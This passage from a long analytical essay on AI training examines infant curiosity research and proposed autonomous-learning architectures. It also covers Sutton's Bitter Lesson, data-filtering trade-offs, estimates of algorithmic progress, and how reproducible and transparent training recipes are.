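If the toy has appeared four times in a row, the model assigns a probability of 5/6 to a fifth appearance (0.26 bits of surprise) and 1/6 to an empty box (2.58 bits). Infants were least likely to look away at around 1.25 bits, or a probability of about 42%.

The effect was small in this experiment. An event one standard deviation from the average complexity raised the rate of looking away by about 5%, which was only just statistically significant. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes, and the increase was 43% in a model that included which toy had appeared just before. Kidd and colleagues did not test whether infants learned more from the events they preferred.

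Later research suggests that infants respond to information gain, or how much an event changes what they expect. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a shape reappears in one of four places. Its first appearance raises the estimated probability of that place from 25% to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, a gain of 0.078 bits. After ten appearances in the same place, an eleventh adds less than 0.001 bits. In an earlier study with this task, information gain predicted infants' looking better than surprise or predictability did.

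This explanation resembles Schmidhuber's proposal to reward a learner for progress, and it doesn't require one ideal level of complexity for every child. De Boer and colleagues also followed 60 children and found a link between sensitivity to information gain at eight months and IQ at three and a half years. The link doesn't prove that curiosity improved the children's thinking, and most of the families were middle-class and highly educated.

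A fixed preference of this kind would produce a changing curriculum, because what a learner finds informative depends on what it already knows. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites studies in which children and adults also favour material of medium complexity.

Newborns' attention to faces is stronger evidence for an inborn rule. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that babies prefer to look at face-like patterns within minutes of birth. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face show the same preference. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* that most studies test human newborns who have already had several hours of visual experience, which is why the animal evidence is useful.

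The rule that draws newborns to faces may be very simple. Dupoux and colleagues describe it as a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. *Face Processing in Early Development* discusses another possibility, that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half. In both cases, a crude inborn filter would steer the infant towards useful data. The filter may also change with age. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* finds that most studies with still images show no preference for faces between one and three months, and that the preference returns after about three and a half months. Very young babies are hard to test, so some studies may have missed a preference that was present.

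These findings support the claim that infants select their input, but they are weaker evidence for a central controller, because several separate mechanisms, each with its own rule, could produce the same behaviour.

### Whether the controller can stay fixed

Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's core policy is "hardwired" and doesn't change during life. Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues (2023) give a reason to doubt this in *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*. They analysed 73 infants' eye movements in the task with four places. Each sequence used a new shape, and the first few appearances always carried most of the information about where it would turn up. As infants saw more sequences, they gave less weight to the later appearances but no more weight to the early ones. The infants seem to have changed how they learned within a single session.

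A fixed controller could still produce this result if the signals it receives can change. System A might learn that late appearances rarely add anything, and M would then apply the same rule to A's new estimate. DiscoRL's rule works similarly, combining fixed weights with a changing memory. The infant study is therefore evidence mainly against a controller whose rules and inputs are both fixed.

### Teachers, schools and evolution

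Children don't choose everything they learn from either. Parents select their toys, schools set their curriculum, and evolution produced the brain they learn with. The contrast with AI may therefore be less sharp than it appears.

Some outside help, unlike a school timetable, follows the child's own choices. *Endogenous oscillatory rhythms and interactive contingencies jointly influence infant attention* reports that caregivers mostly reacted to shifts in infants' attention. When infants looked at an object for longer, caregivers also looked for longer, and spoke more loudly and at greater length.

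Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that a hardwired controller "may seem a bit extreme", since people acquire learning strategies at school. They reply that learning from others can run on a fixed System M. Pointing, a direct gaze or a commanding tone would cause M to send the relevant object or words to System A or B. M would also adjust how much the learner takes in based on how much it trusts the speaker. A child could also learn a strategy such as checking a subtraction by adding the answer back, and store it in A and B without any change to M.

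The reply shows that teaching and a fixed controller are compatible in principle, although no simulation supports this. Children still depend on teachers, since few would work out algebra alone. But a pupil can ignore a teacher, ask a question or doubt an answer, whereas a language model in pretraining can't refuse a batch of data. The paper concedes the point about evolution by placing it in the outer loop. Evolution supplies its rules before birth, while engineers intervene throughout a model's training.

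### Whether the proposed tests would detect autonomy

Dupoux and colleagues suggest testing the parts separately, for example by measuring how efficiently System M switches between ways of learning when conditions change. They also propose comparing the whole system with people. One test would measure how many trials it needs to learn a new video game, and another would measure how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

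In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that a system could pass these tests without learning autonomously, because they measure the result and not the process behind it. This criticism holds for the video-game test. GPT-6 Astra is a close example, since it played ARC-AGI-3 efficiently with fixed weights, after training that OpenAI had arranged.

The language test is harder to pass in this way. If the limit covers all the language a system has ever received, its developers can't make up for slow learning with trillions of tokens of pretraining. But they could still select and order the permitted hours of language by hand, so a pass would show that the system learns efficiently but not that it directs its own learning.

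Kalaitzidis proposes further tests, such as cutting off the feedback from a learner's actions, changing its task and surroundings unpredictably, and comparing it with a system under outside control. The comparison is the most relevant to externalised learning. For example, one robot could decide when to watch and when to practise, while an identical robot followed a recording of the first one's schedule. If both learned equally well, the first robot would have gained nothing from being able to respond to its own progress. Developers can often tell from a machine's code where its choices are made, but they need an experiment like this to find out whether making those choices inside the learner helps.

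Other parts of the audit are less convincing. Kalaitzidis judges the proposal against the requirements of several theories it draws on, including cybernetics, which treats learning as continuous correction through feedback. He describes System B as optimising over stored experience, but reinforcement learning can also update after each action. Dupoux and colleagues define autonomous learning as the ability to select data, switch between ways of learning and sense one's own performance. A system could do all three without satisfying every theory they mention. Kalaitzidis even says that these traditions, taken seriously, undermine the idea of a single autonomous learner.

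The audit also objects that a hardwired System M can't revise its criteria for switching. That ability goes beyond what the blueprint proposes, though the infants who changed how they weighed evidence give the objection some support. Kalaitzidis presents the new tests as candidates that still need empirical work.

### Partial implementations

Ganguli (2026) claims in *TFGN* to have built the first working version of Systems A and M in a language model. Ganguli trained the model, which has about 398 million weights, on prose, then Python code, then mathematics, using a billion tokens of each. An added control layer predicts the network's next state, scales updates according to how surprising the actual state is, and freezes parts that have settled. It receives no labels marking when the subject changes.

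The main result is an 81% reduction in forgetting compared with an older version of the same system, from 0.0601 to 0.0114 on a measure of how much performance on earlier subjects deteriorates. Part of that gain came from a separate change in how the network routes its updates. Compared with a version that had the new routing but no control layer, the reduction was 71%. Ganguli also reports each version's perplexity, where lower is better.

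| Version | Python, after training on it | Python, at the end | Mathematics, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 12.04 | 13.45 | 46.84 |
| New routing, no control layer | 12.84 | 13.82 | 49.61 |
| New routing and control layer | 15.93 | 16.24 | 52.16 |

All three versions had a Python perplexity of about 20 before they trained on code. The version with the control layer forgot the least, but it also learned the least and finished with the worst results in both subjects. A model that learned nothing new would have a perfect score for forgetting. These figures suggest that the layer reduced new learning, although Ganguli writes that it protects old knowledge without doing so.

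The model also covers only a small part of the blueprint. Its "System A" predicts the network's internal state, whereas the original System A learns about the world, and Ganguli does not claim that the model has a System B. The controller affects when and how strongly the model updates, but not what it reads; Ganguli chose the subjects and their order. Ganguli also withholds the details of the mechanism, so other researchers can't easily check it.

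*BriLLM-MetaPred* (2026) describes a language model with a separate controller network. Before each step, the controller reads a summary of earlier steps and makes six choices, which affect whether part of the model may update. The controller's own weights stay frozen during evaluation, even in a mode where the rest of the model can adapt, much as System M stays fixed during a life. *AI Training Manager* applies an older idea from psychology, in which a higher level of thought monitors and regulates a lower one. Here the lower level is a training run, but the program that monitors and regulates it is outside the model.

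### The estimate of "decades"

In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues wrote, without giving a calculation, that fully autonomous learning systems of broad scope are "probably decades away". In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". Among other things, he wants a system to predict how reliable its own predictions are and to act where they are uncertain. He compares this to eight-month-old babies who keep dropping toys from a high chair to see whether everything falls.

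Some of the gap has since narrowed without the A-B-M design. The best models now improve with practice at a board game by keeping notes, and AI agents run many of the experiments that System M is supposed to make unnecessary. These advances weaken the case that progress will take decades, because a system may not need the A-B-M design to acquire the abilities that the paper finds missing. But people choose the game and set the practice schedule, and developers still decide what enters the weights. The estimate is easier to defend for a robot that learns language and movement from raw experience, as a child does, than for software built on a pretrained model.

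## Whether hand-made recipes scale and can be reproduced

Until someone builds a working System M, engineers and their programs will keep choosing what models learn from. How long this can last depends on whether their recipes still help as computing power grows and whether other teams can reproduce them.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against hand-made methods comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge by a large margin. He has four premises:

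- Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so researchers will have far more of it soon after a typical project ends.
- Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but the gains level off and can hold back later progress.
- Time spent on human knowledge is time not spent on methods that exploit computation, although the two could in principle go together.
- Search and learning seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

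He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for finding knowledge and let the system find the rest.

Sutton's evidence is historical. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models did better than programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton chose these histories as examples of the lesson, so they can't show how often human knowledge remains useful. Even the successes he cites contain some human design. He notes that modern vision networks still have convolution built in, which makes a network look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image.

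A data filter looks like the kind of knowledge he warns against, since a rule that discards pages with little punctuation reflects somebody's belief about good writing. But a filter leaves the model to work out its own representation of language, whereas the old chess programs contained human ideas about how to play. Engineers also usually keep a rule because it improved results in test runs, which is a slow form of search.

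It seems more useful to ask whether a choice improves with more computing power. A fixed cut-off doesn't, but a mixture search does, at least up to a point, because more proxy runs give a better fit. Sutton wants the search to be "by our methods, not by us". Olmo 3's pretraining mixture partly meets that standard, but its midtraining mixture mostly doesn't, because people proposed the datasets and chose among them.

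The evidence from filtering is mixed. DataComp-LM found that expert judgement of web pages was a poor guide to filtering, as Sutton would expect. But C4's hand-written rules did better than DataRater's learned selection on question-answering tests, although DataRater was designed for a different goal.

### Learning from experience

Even without filters, a language model learns from billions of pages that people wrote. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this reliance on human data is the real limit. They claim that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. New theorems and technologies lie outside that data by definition. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data won't help for long either, because a stronger model will outgrow it. That leaves the data an agent produces by acting in the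 world, which becomes more advanced as the agent does.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from consequences. If an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the agent is limited to what the expert can appreciate, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it turned out. For a user who wants to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and gradually correct that combination based on the user's satisfaction. They describe this as bilevel optimisation, with the user's feedback in the outer loop and the measured signals in the inner one.

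This would move much of the data selection into the learner, since its actions would determine what it sees, but people would still build the reward network and tools such as AlphaProof's proof checker. Silver and Sutton say today's technology is a sufficient foundation "with appropriately chosen algorithms", which leaves that choice with researchers. According to Physics World, Silver later told a forum in Heidelberg that giving AI the knowledge humans already have doesn't answer how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

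In April 2025 they wrote that progress from supervised learning on human data was "demonstrably slowing", a premise that now looks weaker. Anthropic's figures would have supported it at the time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the company's training data, three successive Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a pretraining loss of 0.279. The loss then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a similar estimate from the evaluator METR, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

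So pretraining was still producing gains. But the figures don't show that human text alone produced them, because developers now also pretrain on text that models wrote or rewrote.

### Why the best filter depends on computing power

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of web text. A strict filter keeps the best 100 billion, each worth 1 unit the first time the model reads it. A loose filter keeps 500 billion, worth an average of 0.6 units each on first reading. Each repeat reading is worth half as much as the one before.

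| Tokens read in training, billions | Value with the strict filter, billions of units | Value with the loose filter, billions of units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 200 | 150 | 120 |
| 300 | 175 | 180 |
| 500 | 194 | 300 |

The strict filter works better for runs of up to about 290 billion tokens, after which the loose one does. If each repeat of the data kept 90% of the previous value instead of half, the crossover would move to about 1,430 billion. A developer therefore can't choose the cut-off without knowing the length of the run and how quickly repeated data loses value.

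In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal and colleagues studied models that match images with captions. They found that a small set of good examples quickly loses value when a model sees it repeatedly, so at some point new examples of lower quality become more useful.

Kojic and colleagues pretrained Mellum 2, a newer language model, on about 10.65 trillion tokens and went through their raw program code three times. They repeated no dataset more than four times because they found that further repetition stopped helping. Under that rule, a run of this length needs at least 2.7 trillion tokens of different text. The stricter version of FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion, enough for about half the run even if it contained no duplicates. The limit of four is not universal, since Olmo 3's developers allowed up to seven copies of their best pages, and Vegesna and colleagues got more out of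 a fixed dataset by changing the size and number of models.

Developers can also vary how strictly they select data as training proceeds. Mellum 2's training mix began with 70% web and general text and 23% code. By the end, it was 59% code and 23% web and general text, all of the latter from the best curated sources. The model trained on a broad selection once, and most of the repeated data was scarce material.

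A single cut-off thus helps at first and then holds the model back, much as Sutton predicts. Engineers can still use the expertise behind it by loosening the filter for the next model. But they have to repeat the work whenever the budget grows, and a cut-off that performed best in a small test may be too strict for the final run even if the test ranked the texts correctly.

### How much better recipes have saved

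If hand-made recipes could not keep improving AI, most progress should have come from larger training runs. Researchers test this by estimating how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same capability. They call this reduction algorithmic progress, although it can also come from better data.

Capability is hard to track over several years because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that model m scores

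σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark, where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 2, a model 0.55 units more capable scores 75%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

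Combining this trend with the computing power used for each model shows how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls. The web version, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates that it falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.8 × 10²³ after two years.

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 provide similar evidence. Radar Digital reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, and that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. But a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that "most" would allow the largest models,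 Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Developers also use computing power to search for an efficient recipe, and counting only the operations in the final training run leaves that out.

Better recipes also weaken laws based on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. At sixfold progress a year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about 15 months of progress.

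### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates of the yearly saving range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older study cited by MIRI | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | About 3 times |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models up to 2025 | Capability on many benchmarks | About 6 times |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training | 16 to 60 times |

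MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models that reached a capability with less computing power than any before them. A comment on the LessWrong copy objects that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

Comparing a new model with one that was trained inefficiently overstates how much training recipes have improved. Suppose one company uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model that an efficient team could have trained with 10²⁵. A year later, another company matches it with 1.7 × 10²⁴. The apparent reduction in compute is 60-fold, but the best recipe improved only sixfold. The larger number may still help predict how soon competitors will catch up with a wasteful leader.

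Some improvements also help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, about three times as many. If the company used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would need 2.5 times as many to match the result. Davidson thinks the difference between the two figures is small in practice because companies probably measure progress every few months, before their computing power has grown much.

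### Separating data from other causes

Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. DataComp-LM kept the model and settings fixed, so its large differences in score came from the data alone. Yearly estimates of progress can't separate the two, because they compare only a model's capability with the computing power used to train it.

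Kojic and colleagues instead kept the data fixed and changed other parts of the recipe. On a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 7 billion weights, they replaced the usual optimiser with a newer one called Muon, and validation loss fell by about 2.5%. On a model with 14 billion weights, they added a layer that learns to predict one more token ahead, which increased training time by 7%. The model then solved 31.1% of HumanEval's programming problems instead of 20.7%, even though validation loss hardly changed. Its results on two reasoning tests fell by more than a point.

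Historical comparisons are harder to interpret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the progress to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network, in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows with scale. The post treats developers' settings as roughly right throughout, except for the balance between model size and data, which the Chinchilla rule corrected in 2022. This history fits Sutton's argument fairly well, since the largest gain came from a general design that makes better use of computation.

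A case from 2021 fits that account less well. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that DeepMind's Gopher matched two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The training text probably explains at least part of this difference, and no algorithm in the Gopher paper obviously does. DeepMind used its own filtered corpus, while the other two families trained on The Pile. In the DataRater experiments, models trained on The Pile also did much worse on HellaSwag than models trained on C4. The Pile has a lot of code and research papers and less of the everyday prose that HellaSwag tests, so the tenfold difference in computing power may not apply to other abilities.

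Post-training can raise capability without changing pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the scale that Ho and colleagues developed.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 gained more than 15 points over GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and o3 beat GPT-4.5 despite a clearly higher one. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length through reinforcement learning. That supports Silver and Sutton's claim that learning from attempts adds something imitation doesn't, and it also shows how much engineers can gain by designing tasks and rewards. Part of the gain comes from extra computation when the model answers, so it is not all a saving in training.

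### What it means to reproduce a recipe

Better recipes help the whole field only if other teams can use them. "Reproducing" a recipe can mean several things, which need different information.

| Attempt | What stays the same | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Everything | The data in its original order, the code, the settings and the random seeds |
| Rebuild | The result to reach | Its own data and enough detail about the method |
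| Transfer | One part of the recipe | That part, and a different model to try it on |

A rerun of the same recipe can look different from the original. About halfway through pretraining Mellum 2, Kojic and colleagues moved it from 32 machines to 16 and kept the batch size constant. The model has 64 sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to eight of them. A separate loss encourages it to use all the experts evenly, and this loss dropped noticeably after the move, although the model had not changed. The software estimates the loss from a running average, and with fewer machines that average covered more of each batch. A team that reran the recipe on a different number of machines could easily think it had made a mistake.

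Recipes also come to include accidents. A program cut some long documents in Mellum 2's training data into identical pieces, and a sorting step placed the copies at the same position in each of the 16 parts of a training phase. This caused 16 small dips in the loss during each phase. The team found no measurable effect on training and left the copies in, because removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult. Anyone who followed the written recipe with freshly prepared data would train a slightly different model.

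### A data mix that didn't transfer

Kojic and colleagues also tried to use part of Olmo 3's recipe to extend Mellum 2's input from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. They took Longmino, the data mix that the Olmo 3 team had published for its own long-context stage, and added it to their existing mix, keeping the model, optimiser and amount of training the same. Scores on RULER, a test of using information in long texts, fell by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points at every length they measured. They tried several other mixes, with very similar results, and could not replicate the gains that Ettinger and colleagues had reported.

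This failed transfer doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Longmino's benefit most likely depended on the data and model it was used with, as Sculley and colleagues' rule that "Changing Anything Changes Everything" would predict. Mellum 2 has a different architecture from Olmo 3. JetBrains also added Longmino to a mix that already contained long recordings of coding agents at work, so the new data may have displaced something more useful. A formatting fault lowered some of the RULER scores, but it affected all the mixes, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

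Another part of the same stage transferred well. YaRN rescales how a model encodes positions in a text so that it can handle longer texts. Google's Gemma 3 team, using a different scaling method, had found it better to rescale only the layers that attend to the whole text and not those that attend to a short window, and the Olmo 3 team adopted the idea. On Mellum 2, this gave a RULER score of 0.64 at about 64,000 tokens, compared with 0.52 when all layers were rescaled and 0.33 when none were. The reason for this holds for any model with short-window layers, because those layers never handle distances longer than their window. There is no comparable basis for deciding how many long documents a model needs.

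Optimiser settings can also fail to transfer between models. When Kojic and colleagues trained the dense 7-billion-weight model using Muon with their training software's default settings, the run diverged immediately. The same settings gave the lowest loss of all on the 14-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model.

### Rebuilding closed reasoning models

When a developer doesn't publish its data, other teams can only try to match its results. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described the method, but did not release the training data. It also reported that reinforcement learning alone had brought Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 47% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

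Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to match this result in *DAPO* (2025). Their first attempt, with ordinary GRPO on the same starting model, reached only 30%. They then changed how training treated overlong answers, how far each update could change the model and how much each token counted. They also replaced any group of attempts that had all received the same reward. Their model reached 50%, and they published the data and code.

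The rebuild succeeded, but it couldn't recover DeepSeek's recipe, which may have used some of the same changes, different ones, or better data. The first attempt used the published algorithm on the same base model and still scored 17 points below DeepSeek's result, which gives a rough idea of how much a published method can leave out.

### What developers disclose

Large developers have commercial reasons to withhold training details. IT之家 reports that laboratories usually keep even the amount of training compute secret, and that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing it would be a competitive disadvantage.

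The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores AI companies on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, and training data was among the areas companies disclosed least about. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The 2025 edition had new questions and new companies, so the fall doesn't simply mean that the same companies became more secretive.

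OpenAI and Anthropic became more open when they published loss curves in late 2026, but the curves show only training results, without the recipes behind them. Kaplan released Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's, as part of a debate about how to pace AI development. Another team can't work out from a loss of 0.237 which data or settings produced it. Outsiders can't check the figures either. OpenAI measures loss on its own program code, and the two companies use different test data, so readers can compare models from the same company but can't compare one company's models with the other's.

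Independent evaluators can see more evidence than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust METR's reading of that material.

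Keeping a training recipe secret may sometimes be safer than publishing it. If a better recipe lets a developer reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the computing power, publishing it helps careless developers as much as careful ones. The discussion in backslashN's Shortform raises a related worry that agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters will fail once smaller, unmonitored ones are enough. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when smaller clusters are close to being enough.

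### What open releases leave out

Even a complete release of weights, data and code mostly records the choices developers kept. Someone with the final Olmo 3 files can see which mathematics sources were used in midtraining, but would have to read the report to learn that the team had considered many others. A list of the rejected sources still wouldn't show which were rejected because the data were bad and which because the test was too short.

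The Mellum 2 report, which came with the weights but not the full training data, explains such decisions more openly than most. The JetBrains team chose one method of balancing work between experts because it was more flexible, although another gave a slightly lower loss in short runs. It also chose the Muon settings that worked on both test models over those that were slightly better on the kind of model it was building. These choices seem reasonable. But an engineer who saw only the final configuration file would probably assume that each setting had performed best in testing, and might copy a compromise that made sense only for JetBrains.

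Teams could keep better records, and AI agents make this easier because they can log every run automatically. But the logs still wouldn't show why someone lost confidence in an approach, or which ideas nobody tried.

These gaps matter most to teams that can't afford to repeat the trials. Pretraining Mellum 2 took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, counting the 2.5 billion weights it uses for each token. At $2.2 million per 10²⁴ operations, the price in the earlier training-run example, that would cost about $350,000. One of the optimiser trials on the dense model, with 105 billion tokens, would cost about $10,000. A university group could pay for a few such trials to check one or two choices, but it could rarely afford to test how all the choices work together, which is where Longmino failed.

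Published recipes still help a company with a moderate budget. For its Mellum 2 model, JetBrains took the basic architecture from Qwen3, the optimiser settings from Moonlight, and the order of training data from Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and other models. Before post-training, Mellum 2 scored higher than the smaller Olmo 3 model on MMLU (70.9 to 62.1) but lower on HumanEval (41.5 to 45.1). JetBrains started from other teams' results, but it also had the engineers and processors to test them on its own model. A group without those resources has to copy a recipe without testing whether it suits its model.
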